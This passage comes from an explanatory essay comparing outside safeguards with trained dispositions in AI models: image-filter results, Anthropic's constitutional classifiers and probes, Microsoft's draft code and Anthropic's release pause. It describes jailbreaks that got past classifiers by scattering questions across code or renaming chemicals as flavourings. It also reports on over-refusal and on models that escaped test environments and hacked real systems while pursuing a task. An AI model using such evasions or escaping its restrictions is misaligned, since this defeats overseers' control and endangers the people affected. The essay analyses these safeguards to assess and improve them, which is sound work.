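| System | Safe image produced | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Unsafe image shown, "Other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% | 2.08% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% | 1.53% |

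The 1.64% figure for Images 2.0 is almost twice the share in OpenAI's April results. OpenAI doesn't explain the change, which may come from different prompts or grading, so the September figures can only be compared with one another.

The new versions showed fewer unsafe images overall and in the "Other" category, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The "Other" category also covers cases that don't involve anyone's likeness, such as religious satire, so the decrease there may have nothing to do with likeness.

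The lack of significance doesn't show that the new safeguards failed to help. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which compares two systems on the same prompts and counts only the prompts on which their results differ. If a new system corrects n failures and introduces none, the test gives

p = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ

The p-value is at best 0.063 with five corrections and 0.031 with six, so an improvement needs at least six corrections to be significant at the usual 0.05 level. In the sexual content category, the share of unsafe images shown fell from 2.07% with Images 2.0 to 0.52% with Sunburst. These percentages are consistent with a drop from four failures to one in 193 prompts. Even a perfect system could have corrected only four failures, too few for a significant result. The test would have needed many more prompts to detect improvements in failures this rare.

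Both new versions produced significantly more safe images and had significantly fewer requests blocked. Similarly, between instant and thinking mode, what the model produced changed much more clearly than what got past the filters. In the category for criminal and other wrongdoing, the unsafe share even rose, from 2.45% to 2.86% for Sunburst and 3.27% for Flare, but these differences were not significant either.

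Small percentages still matter at OpenAI's scale. According to *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), OpenAI's November announcement of the next version, people create 4 billion images a week with the company's products. If one request in 10,000 were as adversarial as those in the September test, about 4,400 unsafe images a week would reach users at Sunburst's rate, and about 6,600 at the rate for Images 2.0. That difference would affect many people, though the test is too small to confirm it.

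### Layers with different evidence

OpenAI's filters are nearly independent, which suggests that a new layer adds the most protection when it examines something the existing layers can't. The video company Runway has designed its safeguards for live generation this way, according to *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026). Runway checks the user's input before generation starts. While the video plays, its software examines individual frames in under half a second and stops the stream if it finds a problem. A final check covers the complete video before anyone can download or share it, because frames that look harmless one at a time may be harmful in sequence.

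The final check comes too late to protect live-stream viewers, but it can still keep the video from spreading. That may be the more important protection for someone whose likeness appears in it without permission.

Some abuse contains nothing that any layer can detect. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that people might use its image generator to bully someone in ways that only the victim would recognise. A picture of a classmate beside a particular dog may be cruel because of something that happened at school. The chat model and the filters have no information about that event, so they all miss the abuse, and another filter of the same kind would too. OpenAI relies partly on user reports in such cases.

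For voices, a trained refusal relies on the conversation and a preset check relies on the sound, which are very different kinds of evidence. Suppose the model wrongly agrees to 10% of requests for imitation, and the check misses 3% of the imitations that follow. Together they would let through 0.3% of requests. If the model imitates a voice unprompted, the refusal doesn't help, so 3% of those imitations would get through.

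However, the image results cast doubt on the 0.3% figure. It assumes that the check works as well on imitations that get past the refusal as on others, but OpenAI's filters did worse on what remained after safe completion. The same could happen with voices. If a user gets past the refusal by describing an actor's voice instead of naming the actor, the output will only partly resemble the voice, so it is also more likely to pass the check.

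## What do these cases imply for controlling more general AI systems?

A preset voice is one of the easiest rules to enforce on a generative model, because it meets four conditions:

1. Few outputs are acceptable. ChatGPT has nine voices, and everything else is a violation.
2. There is a reference to compare with. The developer has recordings of every permitted voice.
3. The output alone reveals the violation. A classifier can recognise the wrong voice without knowing what the user asked for or why.
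4. Stopping is cheap. Cutting off the audio may annoy the user, but it leaves nothing half done.

Image generators already lack a short list of acceptable faces or styles. General text models have further problems, and so do agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or an email account.

### Testing the conditions on text models and agents

A text model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces can produce 10⁵⁰ different ten-piece replies, so no developer can list the acceptable ones. The alternative is a blocklist of forbidden subjects.

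An agent can be easier to restrict, because the developer can limit it to a few tools, folders or payees. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* favours advanced systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and have limited autonomy. A check on a narrower system has less to cover. But a list of permitted actions doesn't control how an agent combines them. An agent that may read the payroll file and email any employee can send everyone's salary to the whole company.

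Most questions also have no reference answer, so developers use written rules that a classifier has to interpret for each reply. A voice check only has to measure how closely the output matches a recording.

Outputs are most difficult to check when their harm depends on context. Instructions for opening a lock are the same whether the reader is a locksmith or a burglar. When an agent deletes 1,000 files, the same command may be what the user wanted or a disaster. To tell the difference, a check would need the user's instructions, and sometimes facts that nobody has given to the system.

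A text answer is as easy to stop as speech, but an agent is harder to stop safely. Stopping it while it moves a company's records may leave them split between two places, and stopping it does not reverse payments it has already made. The check therefore has to come before each important action, which slows the agent down.

### Classifiers for dangerous knowledge

The closest general counterpart to GPT-4o's voice check is a set of classifiers that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original method. Anthropic wrote rules about harmful and acceptable content and used them to generate many artificial examples. These rules are called a constitution, but they are separate from the document that describes Claude's character. Anthropic trained one classifier on the examples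 to judge prompts and another to judge answers as Claude wrote them. If a new threat appears, the company can change the rules and retrain the classifiers without retraining Claude.

Under the rules, for example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an additional 0.38% of harmless requests. Anthropic then offered rewards for breaking the system, and participants found one universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most of the forbidden questions in a field.

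Later attacks exploited the separation between the two classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes users who scattered a harmful question across harmless computer code and had the model reassemble it. Others told the model to replace chemical names with innocent ones, such as food flavourings, so that a classifier reading only the answer would receive something like a cooking recipe.

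A preset check has a similar gap, because a user can record the speech and change the voice afterwards. A coded answer is worse, because the model supplies the dangerous knowledge and the user only has to decode it.

Such disguises also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, but only 32.3% with one style of attack and 49% with another. The difference between the two attacks concerned the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability even less.

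Anthropic addressed this with an exchange classifier, which judges each part of the answer together with the prompt. It was more resistant than the earlier pair but needed 50% more compute. To reduce this, Anthropic added a lighter first stage that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

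In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which calculates a score from the numbers inside Claude as it writes:

score = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations for the current word piece, and w and b are values learned in training. The probe needs very little extra computation because the main model has already computed the activations. In the researchers' example, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per word piece, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

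One unusually high score could block an entire harmless answer, so during training the researchers averaged the scores over 16 consecutive word pieces. A voice check that waits for two low scores in a row relies on the same idea. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the separate classifier, and the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe's errors were more independent of the classifier's than two separate classifiers' errors were of each other, which helps explain why the combination works well. A second check adds more when it uses different evidence from the first, as with OpenAI's prompt and image filters.

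The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. A language model graded the detail.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Real requests refused |
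|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in additional computing. According to Anthropic, the final system adds roughly 1% when used to guard Claude Opus 4.

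The gain in security is less certain because the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities, and chance alone would give one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards during the research. Nobody in the contest found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the contest did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The one vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find. Finding an attack is therefore slow, but these tests can't show that a determined group would fail.

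Over-refusal fell by 87% from the 0.38% in the original study, but by only about a third from the first row of the table. The two intermediate systems refused fewer requests than the final one. A refusal rate of 0.05% would still mean 500 refusals in a million requests, some of them probably justified. The mistaken refusals probably won't affect everyone equally, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A biologist may therefore encounter far more refusals than the average user.

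### Biological content in images

OpenAI applied a similar rule to pictures when it released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. It had asked the model for images, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances like biological toxins. A bioweapons expert judged a few of the results accurate enough to potentially help. In response, OpenAI wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images and applied it to all of the image generator's inputs and outputs.

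The safety reasoning model that checks pictures for other violations also enforces this policy. OpenAI tested it on 772 images and reported recall and precision "comparable" to those of its text filters for biology, but published no figures for either system. OpenAI describes all 772 images as belonging to the risk category. Measuring precision also requires acceptable images, so it is unclear what the model had to distinguish the risky ones from.

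The versions of Images 2.5 that OpenAI tested in September fell below the company's threshold for high biological risk. For the test, OpenAI had them write their reasoning and answers to biology questions inside a picture, then graded the answers. It kept the monitor anyway, as a precaution. An outside monitor is easier to justify as a precaution than a change to the model, because OpenAI can later loosen or remove the monitor without retraining anything.

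Dangerous instructions in a picture usually have to be legible to be useful, so they are harder to hide there than in a coded conversation. But the monitor still has no equivalent of a preset recording to compare the image with, so it has to judge whether a diagram is closer to one in a textbook or one in a weapons manual.

### The case for limits outside the model

An outside limit doesn't depend on how the model has learned to behave. If a user persuades Claude to answer a question about nerve agents, the classifier can still block the answer. Developers can also test the limit on its own. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks. They also cite the original classifier study as showing that the whole system's resistance to attacks depended mainly on the strength of the classifiers.

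A limit covers only what its designers thought to include. Anthropic's weapons classifiers wouldn't block a letter designed to defraud a pensioner, because their rules don't cover fraud. The company could add fraud to the rules, but it would then have to distinguish that letter from an honest request for money, and the difference may lie entirely in facts outside the conversation.

The newest classifiers also depend more on the model than a voice check does. A probe works only if a dangerous subject leaves a recognisable pattern in Claude's activations, and Anthropic has to train a new probe for each model. Anthropic argues that attackers find these patterns much harder to manipulate than the model's final answer. That argument is reasonable for users, who can influence the model only through their prompts, but it gives less assurance that the patterns will stay as easy to read if Anthropic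 changes how it trains Claude.

### The case for trained dispositions

A trained disposition can apply to situations that nobody anticipated when writing a list of rules. Suppose an agent is about to pay an invoice and finds an email suggesting that someone has taken over the supplier's account. The supplier is an approved payee, the amount is normal, and nothing in the task would trigger a weapons filter. An agent trained to protect its user's interests could stop and ask, even if its training never covered this kind of fraud.

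Some evidence suggests that learned behaviour carries over in this way. GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers almost as often in speech as in text, and thinking mode in ChatGPT Images 2.0 produced far fewer pictures that violated policy.

But nobody can say in advance where a disposition will stop working. Chen's modified Qwen3-Omni kept its voice when answering typed questions but lost it when answering spoken ones. Wang and colleagues found that refusals also weakened sharply in long conversations. Someone reading a filter's rules can at least see that they omit fraud, but no comparable document lists the gaps in a disposition.

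The stronger argument depends on the kind of harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how developers test them. He says that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can inspect its inner workings, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back.

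Limits imposed from outside the model are better suited to preventing misuse than loss of control, because developers can specify in advance much of the knowledge to block. Loss of control could take forms that nobody has described, so preventing it depends more on the model's dispositions and on the developer's ability to check them. Withholding a model is also an outside limit, and the broadest one available, because the developer doesn't have to predict what the model would do wrong.

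Amodei believes that with the right choices, developers can make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems in practice, apart from economic and social effects, but considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". Success with current filters is weak evidence against his view, because the disagreement is about systems that don't exist yet.

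### Microsoft's rule on failing a task

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published as a draft on 14 September 2026, is one example of a written standard for a general model's dispositions. The 37-page document is meant to guide the company's models from 2027 onwards (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it in a Reuters interview as a constitution of sorts for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

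THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above finishing a task. Under the code, a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

That last requirement matters because an agent can respond to a block by trying something else. Suppose a check misses 3% of forbidden actions, and an agent that is determined to finish its task tries 50 different ones. If the check's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

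1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

If the agent gives up after the first block, the chance stays at 3%. The outside limit is the same whether the agent gives up or keeps trying, but its effectiveness depends heavily on the agent's disposition to stop. A preset voice check depends much less on such a disposition, because a speech model that slips into the wrong voice isn't looking for another way to produce it.

The rule also makes false alarms more disruptive. If a check wrongly blocks 0.05% of acceptable actions and a task takes 200 steps, about 9.5% of tasks will meet at least one false alarm. An agent that gave up whenever it was blocked would fail all of these tasks, so it would need a way to ask a person for permission to continue.

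Microsoft had not yet used the draft code in training and asked for public comments first. The code is therefore evidence of what one large developer wants from its models, but not yet of whether training produces a model that reliably gives up. OpenAI's experience with its Model Spec suggests that a written rule like this will need its own tests.

### Anthropic's pause on new releases

Anthropic has treated a limit outside the model as a condition of release. In the essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier (most advanced) models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic also limited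 its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

A check that speech output matches a preset voice doesn't have to improve when the model gets better at imitation, because a more accurate copy of a stranger's voice is no closer to the preset. Safeguards against dangerous knowledge may have to improve with the model, because a jailbreak that makes answers worse may leave a weaker model useless to an attacker, while a stronger model could lose just as much quality and still be dangerous. This may be why Anthropic wants a higher standard for more capable models, although the quoted passage doesn't give a reason or specify the kinds of misuse.

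The pause is separate from Anthropic's decision to delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment, broadly how well the model's dispositions match what its developers intend. The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay.

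The company is holding back releases to protect its filters, and it trains the model partly to shape its dispositions. Securing the weights matters for both, because anyone who stole them could remove the filters and retrain the model.

Models already on the market remain available, including two that Anthropic released on 9 November. The company's standard therefore affects what it releases next, and outsiders have no published threshold for checking whether the classifiers have improved enough.

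### What unprompted voice imitation can and can't show

GPT-4o copied a tester's voice despite its training, a failure that a separate check could catch. This matters for more general systems because post-training often makes their unwanted behaviour unlikely, too, without removing the ability behind it.

However, nothing suggests that GPT-4o copied the voice to serve a goal of its own, and it did not time the change for moments when the classifier was likely to miss it. OpenAI's perfect recall in testing therefore measures how well the classifier catches accidental voice changes.

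Agents can fail in a less accidental way. Johnson reports that during the summer of 2026, models from several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, escaped internal testing environments and in some cases hacked into real systems while trying to complete an objective. A model can do this without hostility towards its developers, just by continuing to work on a task when a restriction blocks it. The actions it tries are then no longer random with respect to what the check can catch.

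To learn whether a filter can contain a capable agent, developers have to test what the agent does after the filter blocks it. The voice classifier's success does not prove that a filter can do this, nor does the GPT-4o clip prove that models want to escape their restrictions.
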